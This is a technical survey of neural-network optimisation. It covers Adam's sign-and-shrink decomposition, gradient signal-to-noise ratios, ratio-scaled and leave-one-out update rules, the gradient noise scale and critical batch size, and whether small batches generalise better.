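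*Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) splits Adam in this way into a sign and a shrink factor, and derives what the factor should be. If an optimiser multiplies a noisy gradient by a constant, the constant that brings it closest to the true gradient in expected squared distance is Br/(1 + Br). The quadratic model gives the same factor, but this derivation assumes nothing about curvature. If the optimiser uses only the sign, the best constant is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the minibatch gradient has the right sign. The table compares these constants with Adam's factor for a GSNR of 0.01 and normally distributed noise.

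| Batch size | Br | Best factor for the gradient | Best factor for its sign | Adam's factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Adam's factor is close to the best one for a sign, but Adam takes the sign of the running average of gradients, not of the latest gradient. With the default decay rate of 0.9, the running average has 1/19 of the variance of a single minibatch gradient if the true gradient changes little over the steps being averaged. A Br of 0.1 for one minibatch then becomes 1.9 for the average, which raises the best factor from 0.09 to 0.66.

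Reading Adam's denominator as squared mean plus variance also requires the two running averages to cover the same period. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) shows that when both averages decay at the same rate, the denominator contains exactly the squared mean plus a running estimate of the variance, based on how far each new gradient lies from the previous average. At Adam's default settings, the mean covers roughly the last 10 steps and the average of squares roughly the last 1,000. Subtracting the squared mean from the average of squares then captures any drift of the true gradient over those 1,000 steps as well as noise.

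Balles and Hennig tested the two parts of Adam separately by comparing four optimisers with momentum. Two step along the gradient and two along its sign, and one of each pair also applies a shrink factor. Adam is the sign method with the factor. They trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger network on CIFAR-100, and a character-level language model on *War and Peace*. They chose each optimiser's learning rate by test accuracy and repeated each run ten times.

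On the three image tasks, the results depended mainly on whether the optimiser used the sign. Adam and plain sign descent were nearly indistinguishable on CIFAR-100. The shrink factor never made results worse, and it clearly improved SGD on CIFAR-100 and on the language model, where the two sign methods did worse. On CIFAR-100, Adam and plain sign descent both reached a much lower training loss than SGD but a worse test accuracy, while SGD with the shrink factor did not show this pattern. Balles and Hennig conclude that the sign, rather than adjusting steps by the ratio, causes Adam's poorer generalisation there.

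Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, tested more directly whether the individual ratios matter. At each step they computed Adam's shrink factors, then either shuffled them at random among the parameters or replaced each with the average. They did this separately within each weight matrix, filter or bias vector, so differences between layers remained. Both variants trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 about as well as Adam did. This is evidence that Adam gains little from the ratios of individual weights within a layer, at least in networks of this kind.

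### Generalisation with unequal steps

Different step sizes also change the OSGR, which depends only on the pooled ratio when all parameters share one learning rate. If parameter j has its own learning rate ηⱼ, fixed before the update,

OSGR = Σ ηⱼmⱼ² / Σ ηⱼ(mⱼ² + ρⱼ²/n)

Dividing top and bottom by Σ ηⱼρⱼ² turns this into nq/(1 + nq), where q is the average of the GSNRs weighted by ηⱼρⱼ². Equal steps weight each GSNR by the parameter's gradient variance ρⱼ², so q is the pooled ratio. Steps proportional to 1/ρⱼ² weight every GSNR equally, so q is their simple average. Adam lies between the two. When noise dominates its minibatch gradients, its steps are roughly proportional to 1/ρⱼ, which weights each GSNR roughly by the gradient's standard deviation.

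Suppose parameter A has a variance of 1 and a GSNR of 0.001, and parameter B has a variance of 0.0001 and a GSNR of 0.1. With 100 training examples, the results are:

| Learning rate of each parameter | Weighted ratio q | OSGR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.0010 | 0.09 |
| Proportional to 1 / standard deviation | 0.0020 | 0.17 |
| Proportional to 1 / variance | 0.0505 | 0.83 |

The average GSNR that Liu and colleagues plotted therefore determines the OSGR for an optimiser that divides each gradient by its variance, but neither SGD nor Adam does this.

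Raising the OSGR can slow learning. Moving only parameter B would raise the OSGR to 0.91, but at the same learning rate it would reduce the fall in test loss by 99%, because the squared mean gradient is 0.001 for A and 0.00001 for B. To first order, a gradient descent step on any parameter lowers the expected test loss unless its true mean gradient is zero. Reducing the steps of low-GSNR parameters is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents enough overshooting, or enough fitting of the sampling error in data that the network sees repeatedly, to make up for the slower progress.

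### Scaling steps in large-batch training

In their 2023 work on large batches, Jiang and colleagues (not the group that compared generalisation measures) put the ratio into the optimiser. They wanted to train with batches of tens of thousands of examples, which keep many processors busy but often reduce accuracy. Their method, variance-reduced gradient descent, adds four operations to each update:

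1. Each of k processors (at least eight) computes the average gradient of its share of the batch. For every parameter, the method takes the mean and variance of these k values and divides the squared mean by the variance.
2. It divides each ratio by the average ratio in the same layer.
3. It raises any result below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowers any result above 1 to 1.
4. It multiplies each parameter's step by the result.

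For example, if four weights in a layer have ratios of 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 6, the average is 2 and the multipliers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. In the version for Adam, the multiplier scales the gradient before it enters Adam's running averages.

The multiplier depends on a parameter's rank within its layer, not on whether it has a detectable signal. With eight processors, about 28% of a layer's parameters would take the full step even if their gradients were only normally distributed noise. No multiplier exceeds 1, so the method also shortens the average step, by half in the example above.

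| Task and measure | Batch size | Ordinary optimiser | With ratio-scaled steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT language model, F1 score on question answering | 64k, then 32k | 90.58 (LAMB), 91.04 (Adam) | 91.49 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy | 96k | 74.30% (LARS) | 74.82% |
| Recommendation model, area under the curve | 512k | 0.7787 (SGD) | 0.8013 |
| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, accuracy | 256 | 93.68% (SGD with momentum) | 93.79% |
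| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, accuracy | 8k | 14.57% (SGD with momentum) | 90.57% |

LAMB and LARS are variants of Adam and momentum SGD that also scale steps layer by layer. The BERT scores are medians of three runs, and the new method's other results are averages of five. Jiang and colleagues took the BERT and ImageNet baselines from other papers and ran the rest themselves.

Most of the gains are about half a point to a point, and they grow with the batch size. The much larger gain on CIFAR-10 is measured against optimisers that had essentially failed to train. At a batch size of 8k, the four ordinary optimisers ended between 12% and 21% accuracy, where random guessing gives 10%. Any method that shortens the steps would look good in that comparison, regardless of which parameters it shortened them for. Shuffling the multipliers within each layer, as Balles and colleagues did for Adam, would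 show how much the ratios themselves contribute. One small linear regression result does favour using the ratios, since the test loss was lowest when the minimum multiplier was between about 0.04 and 0.2, and rose as that minimum approached 1, where the method becomes plain SGD.

Jiang and colleagues also report that the generalisation gap shrank by more than 65%:

| | Training | Test | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
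| BERT loss, 64k, LAMB | 1.11 | 1.46 | 0.35 |
| BERT loss, 64k, ratio-scaled LAMB | 1.31 | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet accuracy, 96k, LARS | 78.90% | 74.30% | 4.60 points |
| ImageNet accuracy, 96k, ratio-scaled LARS | 76.28% | 74.82% | 1.46 points |

In both cases, more than 80% of the reduction in the gap comes from a worse fit to the training data. The test results improve only slightly, and only performance on new data matters in use.

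Their theoretical argument for a smaller generalisation gap assumes that each step is proportional to the raw ratio. Under that assumption, a parameter's contribution to the gap is proportional to its squared mean gradient instead of its variance, and the squared mean goes to zero as training converges. The algorithm that produced the results instead divides the ratio by the layer's average, so its multipliers do not go to zero, and a parameter with no signal keeps at least a tenth of its step. The argument therefore does not cover this algorithm.

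### Leaving one example out

Litman and Guo arrive at a rule for individual parameters by asking how an update would affect an example that took no part in it. Take a batch of b examples, leave one out, and update the parameters with the average gradient of the other b − 1. To first order, the loss on the left-out example falls by η times the product of its own gradient and that average, added up over the parameters. Averaging over all b choices of the left-out example gives, for each parameter,

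η · (ḡ² − σ²/(b − 1))

Here ḡ is the batch mean of the gradient and σ² is its variance within the batch, with b in the denominator. The rule is to move a parameter only if this quantity is positive, that is, if

ḡ² > σ²/(b − 1)

For the gradients 2, 1, 3, 2, the squared mean is 4 and the threshold is 0.5/3 = 0.17, so the parameter moves. For 3, −1, 2, −2, the squared mean is 0.25 and the threshold is 4.25/3 = 1.42, so it does not move. Leaving out each example of the second set in turn shows why. The other three gradients sum to the opposite sign when 3, −1 or −2 is left out, and to zero when 2 is left out.

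The quantity ḡ² − σ²/(b − 1) is the unbiased estimate of the squared mean gradient, m², from the earlier discussion of measurement. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring a t-statistic above 1 or below −1. Cockpit's early-stopping rule applies the same threshold to the average of t² over all parameters, whereas Litman and Guo apply it to each parameter at every step.

They describe the threshold as optimal to first order because, among all rules that keep or drop each parameter's step, it gives the largest estimated fall in the loss on new data. But m² is never negative, so a negative estimate for one batch does not show that moving the parameter is harmful on average. The rule is better understood as a filter against gradients that may have the wrong sign.

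In practice the method adds one running average to AdamW. This average, s, tracks the squared difference between each new minibatch gradient and the previous running mean, so it estimates the variance of a minibatch gradient without any per-example gradients. If m̂ is Adam's running mean, the optimiser multiplies each parameter's Adam step by

(m̂² − αs) / (m̂² − αs + λs)

and sets the multiplier to zero when m̂² is below αs. The constant λ controls how gradually the step returns above the threshold. With α = λ = 1, the multiplier is 1 − s/m̂². If m̂ were a single minibatch gradient, its square would estimate m² + ρ²/B, and the multiplier would be an estimate of Br/(1 + Br) with the noise bias removed. The leave-one-out argument and the quadratic model of Schaul and colleagues therefore lead to almost the same adjustment, although one of them ignores curvature and the other is based on it.

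### How strict the rule is

As with early stopping applied to each parameter separately, a parameter whose gradient is pure noise still passes the test on about 32% of large batches. The rule stops it on the batches where its gradient is smallest, so under plain gradient descent the average squared length of its random steps falls by only 20%.

Running averages change these figures greatly. With Adam's default decay rate of 0.9, the running mean of a parameter with no signal has 1/19 of the variance of a single minibatch gradient, while s still estimates the variance of a single minibatch gradient. With α = 1, the running mean must therefore be about 4.5 of its own standard deviations from zero to pass. This happens about 8 times in a million if the gradients are normally distributed and independent from step to step, and s averages over many steps.

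The stricter test also blocks updates to parameters with a real but weak signal. A parameter with Br = 0.25 would pass the single-batch test on about 38% of steps, but the running-average test on only 1%. McCandlish and colleagues' average noise scale for a CIFAR-10 classifier implies Br = 0.064 for batches of 128. A parameter with that value would move on about 0.04% of steps. Training could still proceed if the signal is concentrated in a minority of parameters, but most of the network would hardly change.

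When every batch contains new data, α = 1. For a fixed training set, Litman and Guo derive α = b/(n − b), which compares the signal with the sampling error of the whole training set instead of one batch. With n = 50,000 and b = 128, α is 0.0026.

| Form of the rule | Share of no-signal parameters that pass |
| --- | --- |
| One large batch | 32% |
| Running averages, α = 1 | 0.0008% |
| Running averages, α = 0.0026 | 82% |

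In the last row, the threshold suits an average over all 50,000 examples, but the running mean effectively covers only about 19 batches, or 2,400 examples, and is much noisier. Depending on α, the same formula can freeze nearly every noisy parameter or update most of them. The difference is reduced because the step size grows gradually above the threshold, so a parameter that barely passes gets only a small step.

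### Experiments with the leave-one-out rule

Litman and Guo compared the method with AdamW on tasks where ordinary training memorises or fits noise before it generalises, keeping the architecture and data the same in each comparison.

| Task | Model | Measure | AdamW | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Division modulo 97 | Two-layer transformer | Steps to 95% held-out accuracy | 29,450 | 5,950 |
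| Advection equation, noisy starting data | Physics-informed network, about 1.8 million parameters | Iterations to a relative error of 0.40 | 3,300 | 1,400 |
| Preference tuning, 30% of labels swapped | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Final accuracy on clean preferences | 0.566 | 0.641 |

The first task, a standard example of grokking, is to train a network on a quarter of all division problems modulo 97. The rule cut the number of steps needed to grok by a factor of 4.9 compared with AdamW. Litman and Guo report a single step count for each method, with no spread between runs, and they ran AdamW with the new method's settings instead of tuning it separately. An optimiser's settings can strongly affect how long grokking takes, so the factor of 4.9 may partly reflect a slow baseline.

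The physics-informed comparison has a stronger baseline. The network had to learn how a wave moves along a line from starting data with added random errors, and Litman and Guo measured its error against the exact solution. They used three seeds and tried four learning rates for AdamW. The best was 0.0001 and the next higher one was 0.001, so a better rate may lie between them. The new method used a warm-up. Without it, the method needed 2,500 iterations, and AdamW needed only 1.3 times as many. The method's lowest error was 0.249 with the warm-up and 0.298 without, compared with 0.309 for the best AdamW setting, so much of the gain depends on the warm-up.

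The third task used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher probability than the other. The preferred and rejected answers were swapped in 30% of the training pairs. The model was trained with QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights and trains only small matrices added to them. Accuracy is the share of clean held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The new method also changed the model less than AdamW did. Its reward drift, which measures how far the model moves from its starting point, averaged 0.14 over three seeds, compared with 0.41 for AdamW.

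The two optimisers shared all their settings in the preference experiment, and the rule can only shorten Adam's steps. Some of the reduction in drift must therefore come from shorter steps overall, and a lower learning rate for AdamW might have had a similar effect. The physics-informed experiment gives some evidence against this explanation, because lowering AdamW's learning rate below 0.0001 made its results worse. A direct test would shorten AdamW's steps by the same average amount, regardless of which parameters are noisy.

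Two more experiments added noise to the training data. One network learned to predict the next state of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, and the other learned to reproduce a noisy image from pixel coordinates. In both, AdamW improved at first and then fitted the noise, while the new method kept its error on clean data low without early stopping. On the Lorenz system, the new method finished with a lower error than AdamW's best checkpoint.

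These tasks were all chosen because ordinary training goes wrong on them, so they suit a method that suppresses inconsistent gradients. Clean data are a harder test because a weak gradient may come from a rare but real pattern. A parameter that matters for only a few examples has a low GSNR for the same reason as a parameter that fits noise, so the rule treats the two alike. If one example in 1,000 has a gradient of 1 for a parameter and the rest have a gradient of 0, the GSNR is 0.001. Even in a batch of 128 that contains the example once, t² is exactly 1, which is right at the threshold.

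## Batch size: the noise scale and its limits

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient but takes more computation per update. McCandlish and colleagues derived the gradient noise scale to estimate the batch size beyond which the extra accuracy is no longer worth the computation. They start from the best step for one parameter and extend the argument to a whole network with a single learning rate.

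### Deriving the noise scale

Near the current parameters, the loss is roughly quadratic. Let G again be the vector of mean gradients and H the matrix of second derivatives. An SGD step with minibatch gradient g changes the loss by

−η G·g + ½η² gᵀHg

The average of g is G, and its covariance is Σ/B. Averaging over all possible minibatches gives an expected change of

−η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

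As with one parameter, the noise appears only in the second term, the loss from overshooting. The full noise scale compares the two parts of that term:

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

If H is diagonal, the noise scale B_noise is the sum of hⱼρⱼ² over the parameters divided by the sum of hⱼmⱼ², where hⱼ is the curvature for parameter j. At batch size B, the best learning rate is 1/(1 + B_noise/B) times the best rate for an exact gradient. The expected fall in the loss shrinks by the same factor, so a step with a batch equal to the noise scale is expected to reduce the loss half as much as a step with the exact gradient.

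If the curvature is the same in every direction, it cancels, and the formula reduces to B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|², the inverse of the pooled ratio. Suppose two parameters both have a mean gradient of 1, with variances of 10 and 1,000. B_simple is then 505 examples. If the curvature is 100 for the low-variance parameter and 1 for the high-variance one, B_noise is only about 20, because overshooting in a flat direction does little harm. If the curvatures are swapped, B_noise is about 990.

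Calculating tr(HΣ) is impractical for a large network. McCandlish and colleagues estimated B_noise for one classifier of house-number photographs by computing gradients from batches of different sizes and finding the step along each that lowered the loss most. In that case, B_noise predicted the useful batch size better than B_simple did. They relied on B_simple for their other tasks.

### Trading steps for examples

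Let K be the noise scale. To make as much progress as one exact-gradient step, training needs 1 + K/B minibatch steps, which use B + K examples. Large batches approach the minimum number of steps, and small batches approach the minimum number of examples. For K = 1,000, the trade-off is:

| Batch size | Steps / minimum steps | Examples / minimum examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 6 | 1.2 |
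| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of each. If the noise scale stayed constant, the critical batch size would equal K.

They tested this by training networks to the same target performance at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. They fitted the trade-off curve to the results and compared the critical batch size with the noise scale averaged over one well-tuned run.

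| Task | Unit | Critical batch size | Average noise scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST classifier | Images | 200 | 900 |
| House-number classifier | Images | 500 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | Images | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet classifier | Images | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Autoencoder, house numbers | Images | 40 | 2 |
| Variational autoencoder, house numbers | Images | 200 | 10 |
| Language model | Tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
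| Agent for the video game Dota, one against one | Frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The critical batch sizes differ by a factor of 75,000, and the noise scale is always within a factor of 20 of them. An engineer can therefore use it to choose between batches of thousands and millions of examples, but not between 1,000 and 2,000. The noise scale is too high for all four classifiers and too low for both networks that reconstruct images, and McCandlish and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern.

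### Competing definitions of the critical batch size

Aach and colleagues found the same pattern in newer networks. Their noise scale overestimated the critical batch size for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and underestimated it for language models and diffusion models. They used a stricter definition from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), which puts the critical size where training needs 20% more examples than with a small batch.

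The critical batch size predicted by the trade-off curve depends on its definition. Training at batch size B needs 1 + B/K times the minimum number of examples, so a 20% overhead corresponds to a batch of 0.2K. If the critical size is defined by that overhead, the noise scale should be five times as large even if the theory is exactly right. The noise scale also grows during training, so its value at a given loss is higher than its average up to that point, which widens the expected gap. The overestimate for the classifier is therefore roughly what the theory predicts.

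The results for language and diffusion models are a more serious problem for the theory. At a tolerated overhead of 10%, the curve predicts a critical size of 0.1K, but the measured critical size tended to be above K. The theory is therefore wrong by more than a factor of ten for these models, although the plotted gap between K and the measured size looks much smaller.

When Aach and colleagues allowed a 50% overhead, the gap for the classifier largely closed. They describe this overhead as the original definition of McCandlish and colleagues, but the two seem to differ. If Aach and colleagues calculated it in the same way as the 20% overhead, training at that batch size needs 1.5 times as many examples, rather than twice as many as in the original definition.

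They suggest that uneven curvature causes the errors. In the two-parameter example, B_simple is too low when the noisy parameter is also the sharply curved one, and too high in the opposite case. The optimiser may contribute too, because the derivation assumes plain SGD, whereas Aach and colleagues trained with AdamW and measured the gradients before AdamW rescaled them.

### The temperature of training

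The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When Aach and colleagues multiplied one language model's learning rate by 8 and by 16 at a fixed batch size, the measured noise scale changed by nearly a factor of ten.

McCandlish and colleagues explain this dependence with what they call the temperature of training, which is roughly η/B for SGD with small batches. At a high temperature, noisy steps keep the parameters far from the minimum, so the mean gradient stays large relative to the variance. At a low temperature, the parameters settle closer to the minimum and the noise scale rises. In the linear model with one parameter, the ratio likewise levels off about ten times lower at η = 0.01 than at η = 0.1.

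They tested the prediction by lowering the temperature by a factor of 16 for part of a run, using a smaller learning rate, a larger batch or both. For both a classifier trained with SGD and a language model trained with Adam, the noise scale rose by a factor of about 16 each time and returned roughly to its old value when they restored the settings. The later experiment by Gray and colleagues confirmed only the effect of the learning rate.

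This means an engineer needs a good learning rate before using the noise scale to choose a good batch size. It also affects how to read curves of the noise scale over training. Aach and colleagues lowered the learning rate of their classifiers and language models to a tenth of its peak during each run, so this schedule probably caused part of the late rise in the noise scale.

Well-tuned runs avoid much of the problem. In the language and diffusion experiments, runs with four times the batch size and twice the learning rate had almost identical noise-scale curves. This fits how Adam behaves when noise dominates, as its average movement per step along the true gradient is then proportional to η√B. Quadrupling the batch size doubles that movement but leaves only a quarter as many steps, so η must also double to give the same movement per example.

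### A much larger error in language models

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size of language models from the loss rather than the gradient. They used open OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From a saved checkpoint, they continued training in several branches, each on 2 billion tokens. Each branch multiplied the batch size by a different number k and the learning rate by √k. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

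For both models, this size began near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 texts, or 16.8 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues also estimated the noise scale from batches of 1 and 64 texts, averaging over 4,096 batches. This estimate was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not change in the same way over training.

Aach and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to the definition. A test of whether the loss recovers finds the largest batch that does not break training, which can be larger than the largest batch that uses data efficiently. The test's details support this. At 16.8 million tokens per batch, a branch makes only about 119 updates over 2 billion tokens. Late in training, the loss may fall by less than 0.01 over that many tokens, in which case a branch that learned nothing would still pass.

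But the definition probably explains only a small part of the error. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the formula derived from the 20% definition, a critical batch size of 22.91 · D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. For a run of 20 billion tokens, the length that Aach and colleagues used, the formula gives 1.6 million. If it still holds at 608 billion tokens, the length of the full training runs by Merrill and colleagues, it gives 7.9 million. That is about half of their plateau, so the two definitions seem to disagree by a factor of two, not by several orders of magnitude.

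The rest of the discrepancy must come from the noise scales. Merrill and colleagues measured the noise scale at frozen checkpoints, one text at a time, while Aach and colleagues compared larger local and global batches during training. The models and learning rates also differed. Measuring the same checkpoints with both methods would show how much the method matters.

Full training runs support the larger batch sizes. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model in three ways and then lowered the learning rate to zero over another 50 billion tokens.

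| Batch size in texts | Steps saved | Loss before lowering the rate | Loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |

Using four times the batch size from the start raised the final loss by only 0.002, so a batch of 16.8 million tokens wastes little data here. Increasing the batch size during training gave the lowest loss, but the model trained with batches of 1,024 texts throughout had the lowest loss on the correct answers to a set of standard test questions.

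### Growing the batch during training

If the noise scale K rises during training, a batch size B that suits the start will be too small later. McCandlish and colleagues calculated that B should grow in proportion to √K, so if the noise scale rises a hundredfold, the batch should become ten times as large. Adding one example to every batch saves K/B² steps for each unit of progress, and a schedule uses its examples best when this saving is the same at every stage.

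In theory, varying the batch size during training gives only a modest gain over a good fixed batch size. For a house-number classifier whose critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, the predicted improvement was about 4%, and the measured improvement was somewhat larger.

Later schedules save more because they increase the batch size in place of some of the usual learning rate decay. In SGD, one step at rate η with 2B examples moves the parameters as far on average as two steps at rate η/2 with B examples each, and adds the same amount of noise. Doubling the batch therefore has about the same effect as halving the learning rate, in half as many steps.

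*Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) adapts this rule to Adam. When noise dominates, Adam with learning rate η and batch size B behaves like SGD with a learning rate proportional to η√B, so doubling the batch alone would raise the effective rate by a factor of √2. Wherever an ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate, Seesaw therefore doubles the batch and divides η by √2.

For a learning rate that decays along a cosine curve, this can save at most 1 − 2/π (about 36%) of the steps. Meterez and colleagues came close to this limit with language models of 150, 300 and 600 million parameters, given enough processors to handle the larger batches in parallel. With a starting batch of 256 texts, the largest model reached a validation loss of 2.6883, compared with 2.6904 for the cosine schedule.

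Seesaw works only up to about the critical batch size, which is around 256 texts for the smallest model. With starting batches of 1,024 to 8,192, it did worse than the cosine schedule, and the gap widened as the batch grew. Meterez and colleagues explain this with an optimiser whose steps have a fixed length. If each step is 0.1 long and the parameter starts 0.25 from the minimum, it moves to 0.15, then 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. The gradient contains no noise, so a larger batch can't help, and the parameter gets closer to the minimum only with a lower learning rate.

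Merrill and colleagues instead raise the learning rate by a factor of √2 whenever they double the batch size. Meterez and colleagues predict that this rule eventually makes training unstable. Merrill and colleagues' run went well, but it included only two doublings, on top of a decaying learning rate schedule. They also had a different aim, which was to avoid using too large a batch early in training.

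### Noise scales for other optimisers

The standard noise scale measures gradient error by its squared length, which suits SGD. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, a separate paper from the one on the Takeuchi criterion, derive versions for optimisers that take other kinds of step. If an optimiser uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, its noise scale is

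(sum of ρⱼ)² / (sum of |mⱼ|)²

When every parameter has the same mean and variance, this equals B_simple. Otherwise, it is less sensitive than B_simple to a few very noisy parameters. In the example with variances of 10 and 1,000, it is about 300 examples, compared with 505 for B_simple.

The spectral version of the noise scale applies to optimisers such as Muon. These treat a layer's gradient as a matrix and rescale its main directions (its singular vectors) so that the step is about equally large in all of them. The spectral noise scale replaces the sums over parameters with sums of singular values.

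For sign and spectral steps, the derivation of these noise scales gives only a lower bound on progress per step, proportional to (1 − √(K/B))², so the noise scale K does not mark the batch size B that gives half the maximum progress. The bound is zero at B = K and reaches half its maximum at B = 11.7K. Because the bound is loose, Naganuma and colleagues set the batch size to K/θ² and tune θ by experiment.

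They estimate K by taking the signal from the current minibatch gradient without subtracting its sampling error. For sign steps, parameters with no signal would then give an estimate of roughly 1.5 times the current batch size, however large the true noise scale is. The estimate can therefore show that a batch is too small, but not by how much.

They trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 3.2 billion tokens, ten times for each setting. The table shows validation losses, with batch size measured as the number of 2,048-token texts. Signum is the sign method with momentum.

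| Optimiser | Fixed batch of 64 | Fixed batch of 256 | Growing batch, standard noise scale | Growing batch, matched noise scale | Steps saved with matched scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signum | 3.374 | 3.446 | 3.384 | 3.371 | 67% |
| AdamW | 3.299 | 3.323 | 3.313 | 3.303 | 67% |
| Muon | 3.304 | 3.341 | 3.318 | 3.306 | 67% |

The last column compares the number of steps needed to reach the best loss achieved with a fixed batch of 64. The matched noise scale gave a slightly lower loss than the standard one in all three cases. But a fixed batch of 256 takes 75% fewer steps on the same data and raises the loss by only 0.02 to 0.07, so much of the reduction in steps does not require a noise scale.

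The method was less successful on a model of 1 billion parameters, compared with a fixed batch of 256. It saved 12% of the steps with Signum, but with AdamW it never matched the fixed batch's loss of 2.770, ending at 2.802. Naganuma and colleagues say that handling the running averages in AdamW and Muon remains an open problem.

### When a few examples dominate the batch

Averaging reduces noise fully only if all the examples in a batch have equal weight. The data-selection method that Du and colleagues study weights them unequally. A small selection network gives each training example a weight, and training adjusts this network so that the classifier's next update lowers the loss on validation data. An example gains weight when its gradient agrees with the validation gradient better than the weighted average does. Each gain raises that average, which makes it harder for other examples to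 exceed it, so a few examples end up with most of the weight.

In their measurements, a single example out of 64 or 256 had between 5% and 25% of the total weight. If one of 64 examples has 25% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective batch size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 14. Resampling that one example can change the whole update, which helps explain why the selection network's ratio was about a tenth of the classifier's.

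Larger batches raised the ratio and spread the weight more evenly. Average accuracy over four benchmarks also improved:

| Method | Batch size | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No data selection | | 68.26% |
| Data selection | 64 | 70.96% |
| Data selection | 256 | 72.68% |
| Data selection | 1,024 | 73.75% |

The classifier learns from the same weighted batches, so part of the improvement may come from the classifier's own updates and not from the selection network's signal-to-noise ratio. A higher ratio was also not enough by itself. With a batch of 1,024 but raw images as the selection network's input, accuracy was 68.20%, no better than with no selection. The other results used features chosen to indicate each example's quality, such as its similarity to the validation data.

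### Why small batches can generalise better

In the data-selection results, large batches and high ratios went together with better accuracy. But image classifiers trained with small batches, and therefore with noisier gradients, have often done better on new data. This seems to contradict the claim by Liu and colleagues that a high ratio helps.

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found that at a fixed learning rate, one batch size gives the best test accuracy. This optimal batch size is proportional to the learning rate and the size of the training set. They propose that minibatch noise pushes the weights away from sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and towards broad minima that generalise better.

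Smith and Le's formula for the amount of noise, η(n/B − 1) or roughly ηn/B, is also called the noise scale. With η = 0.1, n = 50,000 and B = 128, it is 39. It has little in common with the noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues, because it depends only on the training settings, is not a number of examples, and falls as the batch grows.

Other studies also link generalisation to the ratio of batch size to learning rate. According to the survey *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (2020), He and others (2019) found a clear negative correlation between the two. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) reports an upper bound on the generalisation gap that rises with the same ratio. It varied the batch size from 64 to 1,024.

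*On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD* (2021) splits a generalisation bound into two terms. A smaller batch lowers the term that measures how flat the minimum is but raises the term that adds up noise along the training path, so the bound has no simple relation to batch size.

Much of the advantage of small batches may come from the extra updates they give in a fixed number of epochs. With 50,000 images and 100 epochs, a batch of 128 gives about 39,000 updates and a batch of 4,096 gives about 1,200. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) found that large batches can generalise as well as small ones if training runs for enough updates. In one case, adjusting the learning rate and batch normalisation without adding updates reduced the gap between small and large batches from 5% to between 1% and 2%.

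In recent experiments, Naganuma and colleagues trained an image classifier with seven optimisers, and a batch of 128 gave a lower validation loss than a batch of 512 with every one. With AdamW, the losses were 0.975 and 1.065 respectively. The larger batch makes a quarter as many updates for the same number of images, so this comparison also cannot separate the benefit of noise from that of extra updates.

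The contradiction with the GSNR comes mostly from confusing disagreement between examples with sampling noise. Suppose the earlier gradients 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3, −1, 2, −2 come from two complete training sets. If every batch contains all four examples, neither set has any sampling noise, but their GSNRs are still 8 and 0.06. If each batch contains one example, both sets have sampling noise, but updates from the first set always lower the parameter, while updates from the second sometimes raise it.

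With the parameters fixed, changing the batch size changes the sampling noise but not the GSNR or, to first order, the OSGR. Agreement between examples and some sampling noise during training could therefore both help generalisation.

Batch size still affects the GSNR for single examples, because noisy steps lead to different parameters. In the linear model with one parameter and η = 0.1, this GSNR settles at 0.053 with a batch of 1 and at 0.0005 with a batch of 100. It is higher with the smaller batch only because the noise keeps the parameter further from its best value, which makes the test loss worse. The result appears to resolve the contradiction in favour of Liu and colleagues, but a high GSNR in a small-batch run can be a side effect of the noise and need not mean that the network has learned better features.

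Language models mostly see each text once during pretraining, so there is little memorisation for gradient noise to prevent, but small batches may still help. In the experiments with 160 million parameters, a batch of 64 gave a lower validation loss than a batch of 256 for every optimiser of the five except the sign method without momentum. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that even plain SGD becomes competitive at very small batch sizes. It suggests that language models stop training far from convergence, where small batches use data efficiently. If so, small batches help by making more progress per token, as the trade-off curve predicts, and a large batch is worthwhile mainly when it saves enough time.
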